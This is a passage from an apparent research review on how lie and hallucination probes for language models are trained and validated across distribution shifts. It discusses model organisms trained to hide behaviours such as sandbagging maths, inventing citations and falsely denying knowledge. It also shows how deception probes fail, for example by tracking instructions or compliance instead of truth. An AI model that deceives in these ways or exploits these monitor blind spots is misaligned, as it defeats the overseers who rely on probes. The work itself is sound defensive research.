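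Role-play labels mark replies that actually deceive, but the character's incentive predicts the label, so a probe may learn to detect the incentive instead. DolusChat, a dataset of about 130,000 replies, avoids this by pairing a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt. But the prompt contains the relevant facts, so a probe may merely learn to detect replies that contradict the prompt.

For the follow-up question, Cooney and colleagues told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The lies were about which country a city is in. The probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". Some of the lying models answer no, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting "yes". However, every lie still follows an instruction. The method also relies on the model knowing what it has done. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3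 70B about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time.

### How a truth probe can end up backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show why these extra properties matter. The system prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to tell to an ally, while giving a rival the opposite number. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect the secret number, using only conversations with allies. In every example, the secret number is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the data can't determine which of the two the probe learns. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the secret number has an AUROC of 1 − a for the expected answer.

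Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to the rival in every test conversation. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number when the model was talking to rivals. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true number could therefore still be read from the activations, although the first result alone could easily look like evidence that the model had learned to hide it.

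The mixed training set was about twice as large, and the number was written in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that mixed training would work as well for knowledge the model has to recall. Ally-only training also doesn't always produce an inverted probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer every time, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Testing on more ally conversations wouldn't show which kind of probe a developer has. Two probes for an instructed Llama 3.1 8B were both 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986.

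### Fifteen personas

Role-play can separate truth from expected answers in a similar way. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts. Five are from the real world, such as an astrologer, five are from fiction, such as a Harry Potter wizard, and five are from history, such as a phrenologist. They collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions that a persona would get wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once as the persona, giving 8,916 responses.

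In the first test, each answer stays with the prompt that produced it. A probe can pass this test by recognising the persona prompt, since every false answer comes with one and no true answer does. In the second test, the researchers put the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt, so only the answers differ.

They ran eight earlier probes, including two with nearly the same instruction-based training data. Zou and colleagues designed one, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues adapted it to make the other. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

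| Training target | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instruction (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies under one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |

Two other probes, each built from a single question answered yes and no, did badly even with separate prompts.

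When the researchers put both answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt, the follow-up probe scored 0.991, so its earlier failure wasn't merely due to an inserted answer that the model would not have written in that context. The score of the probe trained on replies under one prompt barely changed, perhaps because its training data had already stopped it from relying on the prompt.

Results from the two instruction-based probes suggest caution in ranking targets from a single model. On Llama, the Zou version did much better under the shared prompt. On Gemma 3 the order reversed, with the Zou version at 0.201 and the Goldowsky-Dill version at 0.613. The two probes use nearly the same label but differ in instruction wording, fitting method and the layer they read. Those choices evidently matter a great deal, so a developer should test a probe on the model it will monitor.

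### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to find out what the probes had learned. In each test, a suspected confounder conflicts with the truth.

The likelihood test uses a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model assigns a much higher probability to another wrong answer than to a right one. A probe that treats unlikely answers as lies will therefore flag the true ones. A probe could plausibly learn this mistake from the original persona data, where the true answer was the more likely of the two in 83% of pairs.

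In the persona belief test, the system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt also allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora. A probe that evaluates answers by the character's beliefs will flag the correct answer, 42.

The compliance test gives the model a sum, such as 7 + 6, and requires the answer in square brackets. The model's reply is either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format.

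| Training target | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction (Zou) | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-played deception | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies under one prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.999 or higher | 0.993 | 0.141 |

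Every probe in the table was below chance on compliance, so they all tended to score a broken formatting rule as more suspicious than a false sum. This may be because developers train models to be honest, which usually makes lying a kind of disobedience. A monitor that confuses lying with disobedience could miss a lie that somebody ordered the model to tell, and raise a false alarm when the model disobeys and tells the truth.

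*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of such a false alarm. A model was asked to play a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but a standard instruction-based probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

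### Training on answers that break the instructions

Von Klinski and colleagues train their own probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions paired with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false. The model assigns more than 99% probability to the obedient answer, so a probe that relies on likelihood or obedience will get these examples wrong during training.

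On Llama, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.980 with separate prompts, 0.976 under the shared persona prompt, and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the perfect scores are expected, because they designed the training data to separate truth from those confounders. The persona result is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. But under a persona prompt, the true answer is also unlikely and goes against the instructions, so this test partly overlaps with what the probe was trained to handle.

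They expect that other confounders remain, and the follow-up probe's results provide some evidence for this. On Gemma 4, the probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, possibly because the model answers "did you lie?" in character. For example, a flat-earther character who has just said that the Earth is round would believe that statement was false.

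Changes other than the label also improved the probe. The researchers started from an older probe that reads the last token of a statement and changed it step by step.

| Version of the truth probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Reads the token that ends the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Also uses chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
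| Also learns from answers that break instructions | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement under the persona prompt came from reading a different token. The added examples were necessary for the compliance test, and they seem to have mattered more on Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe scored 0.215 under the persona prompt and the new probe scored 0.988. On Gemma 3, however, the new probe scored 0.900, slightly below the 0.934 of the probe trained on paired replies, and its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693. Books and fan sites describe that world in such detail that facts about it may be hard to separate from facts about the real one.

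A developer can apply the same idea to other labels by filling all four combinations of instruction and answer:

| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest | Label 0 | Label 1 |
| Told to lie | Label 0 | Label 1 |

With equal numbers of examples for each combination of instruction and label, the instruction no longer predicts the label. Models rarely disobey the instruction, so the developer would have to write some of the disobedient answers, and a probe trained on supplied text may behave differently on text the model generates. Balancing also works only for known confounders.

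### Models trained to lie

A prompt can cause a model to lie, but a model could also learn during training to conceal something, with nothing in the conversation to reveal it. Cooney and colleagues compared the two cases.

Their prompted test, Varied Deception, contains about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. The lies come from 64 prompts that use pressure, role-play or direct orders, and another 64 prompts encourage honesty. The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Detection generally improved as models became more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 for four detectors.

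They then trained 13 model organisms, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, including the ones that deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately fail maths questions in English, invent citations when they discuss AI safety, or avoid helping with anything that could harm animals. Each reasons openly about its hidden behaviour, then denies it in its answer. The researchers also asked the models about behaviours they didn't have, for which the honest answer was no.

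The instruction-based detector, which Cooney and colleagues call the Apollo probe, follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. Another detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and checks its answers for unusual probabilities. The table gives median results for lies the original models were prompted to tell and for lies the organisms told.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Trained | AUROC: prompted | Trained |
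|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based (Apollo) probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The follow-up probe kept more of its balanced accuracy than the other two detectors, which were practically useless by that measure. But the two probes had the same AUROC on trained lies, so some of the difference between them must come from their thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, which may not suit questions about a model's secrets. If the scores of lies and honest answers were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Recalibrating on honest answers to similar questions might therefore recover some of the Apollo probe's performance,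 though not enough to make it reliable.

A threshold also explains why the original probe's detection rate was corrected from 96% to 73.2%. The released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by the average score over its tokens.

The two probes also failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt, rather than training, to make the original model deny knowing the user's gender, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, so it couldn't detect this type of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

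A fourth detector, a language-model judge that reads the chain of thought as well as the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. This figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning like this, the judge scored only 0.53, while the Apollo probe scored 0.84. Such a judge is a good choice while models reason openly, but internal monitors are most needed when models don't.

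The organisms may be too easy a test. Cooney and colleagues trained them on transcripts from models prompted with a description of the hidden behaviour, after removing the prompt. The organisms' lies may therefore resemble prompted lies more than lies that arise by accident in ordinary training.

### Transfer across Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers several kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four models. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instructions have near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the datasets, again with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

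In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used Mistral Small 3.1 24B to test several more elaborate probes on four of the datasets. They trained the probes on standard examples plus some from DolusChat. The table gives AUROC for an ordinary linear probe at two depths in the network, and for one trained on the same kind of lie it is tested on.

| Kind of lie | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Trained on the same kind |
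|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be something it isn't, such as human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The probe in the last column reads activations after a follow-up question, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the comparison shows that the activations usually contain enough information to detect the lies, and that probes trained on other kinds of lie don't use it properly. Neither greater depth nor a more complex classifier solved the problem, and a probe that allowed for interactions between features had a lower average AUROC than the linear one.

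In the last row, the ordinary probe ranked lies as more honest than true answers, which may be due to the compliance confounder. A model that denies knowing how to make something dangerous is doing roughly what its safety training encourages, while admitting that it knows may be closer to breaking a rule.

The dataset of wrong answers to hazardous questions also has a labelling problem. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with 34% of them in the examples labelled as lies and 13% in those labelled honest. Some supposed lies may therefore be correct answers, which could help explain why even a probe trained on this dataset didn't score close to 1.

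*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained small neural networks on the benchmark's instructed lies. An example counted as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The label therefore marked actual lies, but it still coincided with the instruction to deceive. The networks with the most data and the fullest access to activations averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of the same type and 0.67 on other types. On Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between instructed lies and other types was smallest for the dataset in which the model claims to be something it isn't. Prompts in that dataset can also tell the model to lie.

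Beyond about 560 examples, AUROC continued to rise on instructed lies but fell slightly on most other types, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Collecting more of the same lies is therefore a poor way to fix a transfer problem.

Training on several datasets seems more promising, as it was for factual errors. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, leaving out a different dataset each time and testing the probe on it. Excluding denials of hazardous knowledge, the average AUROC was about 0.92, about the same as for the best direction they had built from role-play.

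### Using the model's knowledge as the target

Al Zami and colleagues built that role-play direction without any labelled lies. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. The original set of characters, taken from other researchers' earlier work, produced a direction that failed on denials of hazardous knowledge. Its AUROC was 0.148 at the layer the benchmark uses. The deceptive characters in that set all controlled what they revealed, but none claimed to be ignorant.

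Adding characters who falsely deny knowing things, along with honest counterparts, improved the ranking of those denials. On three of the four models, the new direction also transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. But it mostly detected the wording of a denial. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", it separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions did on Llama and Qwen.

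The researchers then tried whether the model knows the answer as a surrogate, which is closer to what makes such a denial a lie. They used 60 general questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. They inserted the same denial after each question, so the wording of the reply could not distinguish the two sets. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets as a "knowledge direction".

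The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. This gives some support to choosing a surrogate that matches the mechanism of the lie. However, the two sets of questions differed in other ways, and a simple text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. The direction also shares its question format and system prompt with the benchmark, which may have improved its results.

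A monitor trained on this target can't detect every lie. If a model playing a spokesperson gives a false reason for a product recall, detecting that it knows the real reason isn't enough, because an honest spokesperson would know it too. The monitor would also have to determine whether the reply contradicts that knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of a dataset's honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

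### One general target or several specific ones

FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that strategic deception probably requires a model to represent both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving someone, because otherwise it couldn't keep its story consistent. A probe that found those representations should therefore work as a lie detector across many topics. The paper concedes that a reflexive denial may not involve these representations, and that researchers have done little to establish when probes generalise.

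Natarajan and colleagues favour several specific targets instead. They trained 2,000 instruction-based probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the facts were mostly short, simple statements, so the choice of content could matter more with realistic conversations.

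They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment, bluffing and inventing sources, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| One probe for everything, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specific probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 |

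The specific probes raised AUROC by 0.108 on average, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The largest gain was on MASK's set of lies about known facts, where the standard probe scored 0.374 and a probe trained on giving convenient but inaccurate answers scored 0.697.

This comparison favours the specific probes in two ways. First, the researchers chose each one using the test labels, so some of the winners were probably lucky. When they instead chose a probe on half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, which is far more than the 6% expected by chance but too little for a developer to count on the full gain. Second, the general probe had little chance to become general, because each probe learned from a single pair of prompts and the researchers chose the winner using 150 examples from three of the datasets.

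They also tested whether a developer could choose the right probe in advance. They instructed a model to produce examples of each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, and was among the best three for 8 of them. Random rankings would have placed it there for only 3 types. This is moderate support for specific targets, weakened because the test lies also came from instructions.

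More varied instructions don't necessarily make a better general probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained a version of the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' data, its median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The change varied widely by model, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B.

Each additional probe adds false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest answers independently, together they will flag about 15%. Keeping the total near 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% for each probe, and detection rates can fall sharply at thresholds that strict. Developers may need fewer than 16 probes, though, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of their deception probes fell into four groups, and that probes in the same group often flagged the same answers.

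Yoo and Skapars also found limited overlap between kinds of deception. For each of three tests, they searched for directions that help a role-play probe transfer. Each search selected between 7 and 14 directions, and only five directions were selected in more than one search. A language model that saw only training examples gave three of those five its highest score for generality. Different lies therefore do seem to have something in common, but a probe restricted to it would miss signals that are useful for a particular kind of lie.

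A narrower outcome can also be easier to detect. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for outright false claims caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, while a combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9%. The two figures cover different sets of deceptive runs, so they don't prove that the narrower training target was better. It may still suit some operators, such as one running a shopping agent who cares mainly about false claims that the agent has placed an order.

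That operator can name the lie in advance, collect examples of it under many prompts, and train on those. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal can't do this, so the better starting point is a general probe trained on several kinds of lie and on examples where telling the truth means disobeying the prompt. The auditor can then add specific probes for the lies they consider most likely, such as a false denial of knowledge.

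## Testing a surrogate target before relying on it

A probe can score well on held-out data and still fail after a shift, so a developer needs evidence from actual shifts before choosing a training target. There is no standard procedure for this. The one below adapts medicine's trial-level analysis and adds checks from research on probes:

1. Name the class of shifts that the monitor will face.
2. Label the outcome on a random sample of answers from each of several shifts in that class.
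3. Train a direct probe and a surrogate-trained probe on the same inputs.
4. Add a direct probe trained on varied data and a detector that reads only text.
5. Test all of them on cases where suspected confounders oppose the outcome.
6. Compare the results shift by shift.
7. Accept the surrogate target, restrict it to certain shifts, or reject it.

### Shifts, labels and probes

A developer can sample from a class such as "new topics in the same customer-support app" by listing the topics and picking some at random, but "any new prompt" is too broad to sample from. The developer should fix the class before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily define it as whichever shifts the surrogate happened to work on.

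The sample of labelled answers must be large enough to show a change. If about 30% of answers are wrong, labelling 500 before a shift and 500 after it gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points for the difference, so a real rise of five points would often go unnoticed. Asking the same questions both times usually reduces the standard error.

A language-model judge can do most of the labelling, but its error rates may change with the shift. Schultzberg gives an example in which a judge correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it correctly labels only 87% of the good answers from a new version of the system, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. More labels from the same judge would only make the wrong figure more precise, so people need to check a sample from both sides of each shift.

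An average can also misrepresent what a model is doing. In the secret-number game, Jayabahu found that two models gave rivals the same number every time. That number was wrong about half the time, so the average looks like occasional lying. Splitting the results by the true answer makes it obvious that the models' answer never changed.

The direct and surrogate-trained probes should use the same training questions, layer, tokens and number of examples. The developer also has to choose settings without looking at the test shifts. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of factual errors, fixed one layer for all its transfer tests for this reason. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows how much settings can matter. An existing detector, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned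 for Dolly, and 0.50 with settings tuned for another dataset.

The developer should freeze each probe after training. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. When a probe was refitted for each version, using only conversations with allies, its AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the variation came from the refitting. But on a harder task, where the model had to work out the secret number, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000. A monitor that will run unchanged should be judged by the frozen probe's score, while a refitted probe can show whether the information is still in the activations.

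The surrogate should also match or beat a direct probe trained on varied data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one kind of lie scored about 0.28 on other types of truth and falsehood, while one trained on all the kinds did well on each. *DRIFT* reports a similar result with four question-answering datasets. But every test dataset also contributed training data, so neither result shows that a probe trained on varied data transfers to unseen datasets. A better test is to train on all shifts but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each shift.

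### Detectors that exploit how a benchmark was built

Comparing a probe with a text-only detector shows how much the probe gains from access to activations. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) makes this comparison for deception monitors. The comparison is useful even if the developer would never deploy a text-only monitor, because a benchmark's wording can reveal the answer.

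*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. In four of them, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one. A control that compares the wording of the answers, without using activations, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of these four. A probe introduced in the paper scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

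The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B on three of the benchmarks. SAPLMA is an earlier probe trained on whether statements are true.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Direct probe (SAPLMA) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

SAPLMA scored close to chance on HaluEval, so not every probe exploited that benchmark's wording. But a high score on HaluEval does not show that a probe detects anything beyond the wording. On the other two benchmarks, the direct probe beat the control and the entropy probe did not. This favours the direct target, but only under familiar conditions, because the researchers trained and tested within each benchmark. In a separate transfer test, their own probe scored 0.80 on HaluBench but 0.52 when they moved it to another benchmark, RAGTruth.

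Small differences in these results deserve little weight because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results include a 0.78 and a 0.39. The control's score on HaluBench is about 0.50 in one figure but 0.77 elsewhere. The control also isn't a realistic monitor, since it uses the reference answer. A developer would do better to train a text classifier on the same labels as the probe.

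A detector can sometimes score well just by identifying which task the model was doing. RAGTruth combines three tasks, and Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of its responses when it turned structured data into prose, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a rule flagging all responses to the structured-data task, and only those, had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as an entropy probe (0.71) and SAPLMA (0.70). ReDeEP scored 0.73 overall, but 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks. A developer who reported only the overall AUROC would mostly be measuring how well the detector distinguishes the tasks.

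### When the confounder opposes the outcome

The persona and compliance tests by von Klinski and colleagues check lie detectors on cases where a suspected confounder conflicts with the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) does the same for factual errors, where the confounder is the model's own judgement of its answer.

Lu asked four models questions about mathematics and films, eight times per question, and kept the questions that produced both right and wrong answers. Each model then judged one right and one wrong answer per question. The informative cases are confident misjudgements, such as when a model answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and then gives that answer a 0.86 probability of being correct. A correctness detector should rank correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses.

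Lu built a detector from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers in one subject, then tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons (four models, two subjects), it ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher. Although it was built from correctness labels, the detector tracked the model's opinion. Lu deliberately selected cases of disagreement, so the result doesn't show how often such a detector would fail in use. But it means that switching from self-evaluation labels to correctness labels may achieve little unless the training data include cases where the two disagree.

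Lie detectors also need to be tested on responses that resemble deception but are not deceptive. Gupta and colleagues asked models for sarcasm, "wrong answers only" in a game, answers in the role of a medieval peasant, and translations or rehearsals of a deceptive line. They labelled all of these responses honest, but the instruction-based and role-play probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often flagged them as deceptive.

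Whether these are false alarms depends on what the monitor is meant to catch. If it is meant to catch any contradiction of the model's default belief, it should flag the peasant who insists that the Sun circles the Earth. So the developer needs to decide how to label such cases before running the test.

### Comparing effects across shifts

The next step is to check for trial-level association, meaning whether the shifts that raise the surrogate most also add the most errors. Schultzberg shows how to study this for changes to AI products, where the surrogate is an offline test score.

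The paper uses two constructed cases to prove that a score can have either individual-level or trial-level validity without the other. In one case, the score meets the Prentice conditions within every product change. Each change raises the score by 1 or 2 units, but the relationship between score and outcome differs between changes, so the outcome improves by 1 unit after half of them and worsens by 1 unit after the rest. The size of the increase in the score gives a team no information about whether the outcome improved.

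In the other case, each change affects the score and the outcome by the same amount, so its effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But among people using the same version, score and outcome vary independently, so knowing which version a person used still helps predict their outcome after their score is known. The score therefore fails the Prentice conditions.

Measurement noise can make a good surrogate look poor:

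observed R² = reliability of the score effects × reliability of the outcome effects × true R².

Reliability is the share of the variation between measured effects that is real rather than sampling error. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and a true R² of 0.6, the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting the known sampling variances before calculating R² corrects for the sampling error. In simulations with 200 changes, equal amounts of noise and real variation, and a true R² of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53.

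Noise can also make a poor surrogate look good. If a sample happens to contain harder questions after a shift, uncertainty and the error rate will both rise. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, where the measurement errors in the surrogate and the outcome had a correlation of 0.5, the average estimate of R² was 0.98 when the true value was 0.6. Monitors are particularly vulnerable to this because the same answers can supply both measurements. A developer can avoid it by measuring the surrogate on a random half of the questions and the outcome on the other half.

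Pooling different kinds of change has a similar effect. Suppose the score doesn't predict the outcome among prompt changes or among model changes, but model changes have larger average effects on both. The pooled data will then show an association between score and outcome. In Schultzberg's numerical example, R² is 0 within each of two classes and 0.81 overall.

Schultzberg turns the corrected estimates into a rule for product teams. If x is the measured rise in the score after a change, the expected effect on the outcome is

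m(x) = μ_Y + [Ω_SY / (Ω_SS + σ_S²)] × (x − μ_S).

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of such changes on the score and the outcome, Ω_SS is the variance of the true effects on the score, Ω_SY is their covariance with the effects on the outcome, and σ_S² is the sampling variance of x. If the effects are normally distributed, the probability that the outcome did not improve is Φ(−m(x) / √v), where v is the variance in the outcome effect that x does not explain and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

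The team ships the change if this probability is at most, say, 10%, and drops it if the probability of an improvement is at most 10%. Otherwise it runs a live test on users. In Schultzberg's main example, with a true R² of 0.6, the team ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02. It therefore ships 14% of changes, drops 6%, and runs live tests on the remaining 80%.

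Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 headline changes from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were quite reliable (0.93 and 0.74), but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Under the rule, a new headline could ship without a live test only if its clarity rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed a live test. Clarity may predict clicks poorly because a clear headline can satisfy a reader's curiosity without a click. The example shows that measuring a surrogate precisely doesn't help if it is a surrogate for the wrong outcome.

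Monitor developers can use the same approach by treating each shift as one observation, correcting for noise, and keeping different classes of shift apart. They also need the AUROC after each shift, because a monitor has to evaluate individual answers, whereas a product team uses averages to decide on a whole change. Developers may have labels from fewer than ten shifts, and even with 100 past changes, a fifth of Schultzberg's simulated datasets produced a rule that shipped more bad changes than it was meant to. Product teams can always run a live test to observe the outcome, but nobody may be able to label strategic deception.

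### An invented example with eight shifts

Suppose a developer is considering semantic entropy as the training target for a monitor of factual errors. The developer measures entropy and errors on separate samples, each large enough to make sampling error negligible. The middle columns of the table give changes in percentage points. The last column gives the entropy probe's lead in AUROC over a direct probe trained on varied data, where 1 point equals 0.01. The figures are invented.

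| Shift | Answers with high entropy | Wrong answers | Lead of entropy probe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages added | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Formal tone | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning on an outdated manual | 2 | 5 | −8 |
| Longer questions | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Persona | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Misspelled questions | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Questions in Spanish | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Legal questions | 14 | 12 | 5 |

The fitted line is

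change in errors = 1.34 + 0.73 × change in high-entropy answers,

with an R² of 0.87 (95% interval about 0.43 to 0.98). A ninth shift then raises the share of high-entropy answers by 7 points, so the line predicts 6.5 points more errors. The 95% prediction interval for a single new shift is

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²).

Here s is the typical distance of the points from the line (1.80), t is 2.45 for eight points, x₀ is 7, x̄ is the average change in high-entropy answers (5), and the sum is 232. The interval runs from 1.8 to 11.2 points, so errors have almost certainly increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

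If the operator can tolerate up to 5 points more errors, this is not enough to decide, and the developer has to label some answers from the ninth shift. The same is true if entropy doesn't change, which gives an interval of −3.6 to 6.2. Entropy would have to fall by about 2 points or rise by about 12 to settle the question without labels. Only two of the eight earlier shifts changed entropy by that much.

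The last column is more directly relevant to the choice of training target. The entropy probe leads by 3 points on average, but the prediction interval for its lead after a new shift runs from −8.8 to 14.8. The interval is this wide mainly because of the fine-tuning result. Without that shift, the average lead is 4.6 points and the interval is 0.1 to 9.1. The developer could therefore use the entropy probe only for changes in the prompt, language and topic, and use the direct probe after fine-tuning.

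This restriction is plausible because fine-tuning can replace varied guesses with consistent errors. But the developer thought of the restriction after seeing the results and based it on one case of fine-tuning, so it should remain provisional until the developer has tested it on new shifts of both kinds.

### How little four datasets can establish

Kossen and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and *DRIFT* all studied transfer mainly on four question sets. Splitting the eight invented shifts into two groups of four shows how little one can learn from so few.

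| Shifts used | R² | Predicted rise in errors after the ninth shift | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, longer questions, misspellings, Spanish | 0.62 | 6.0 | −1.7 to 13.6 |
| Passages, formal tone, persona, law | 0.92 | 6.9 | −4.0 to 17.9 |
| All eight | 0.87 | 6.5 | 1.8 to 11.2 |

Four shifts are too few to rule out a fall in errors in either group. The group with the higher R² has the wider interval because its shifts lie further from their fitted line, while the larger range they cover raises R². By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.9 from four points has a 95% interval from −0.45 to nearly 1.

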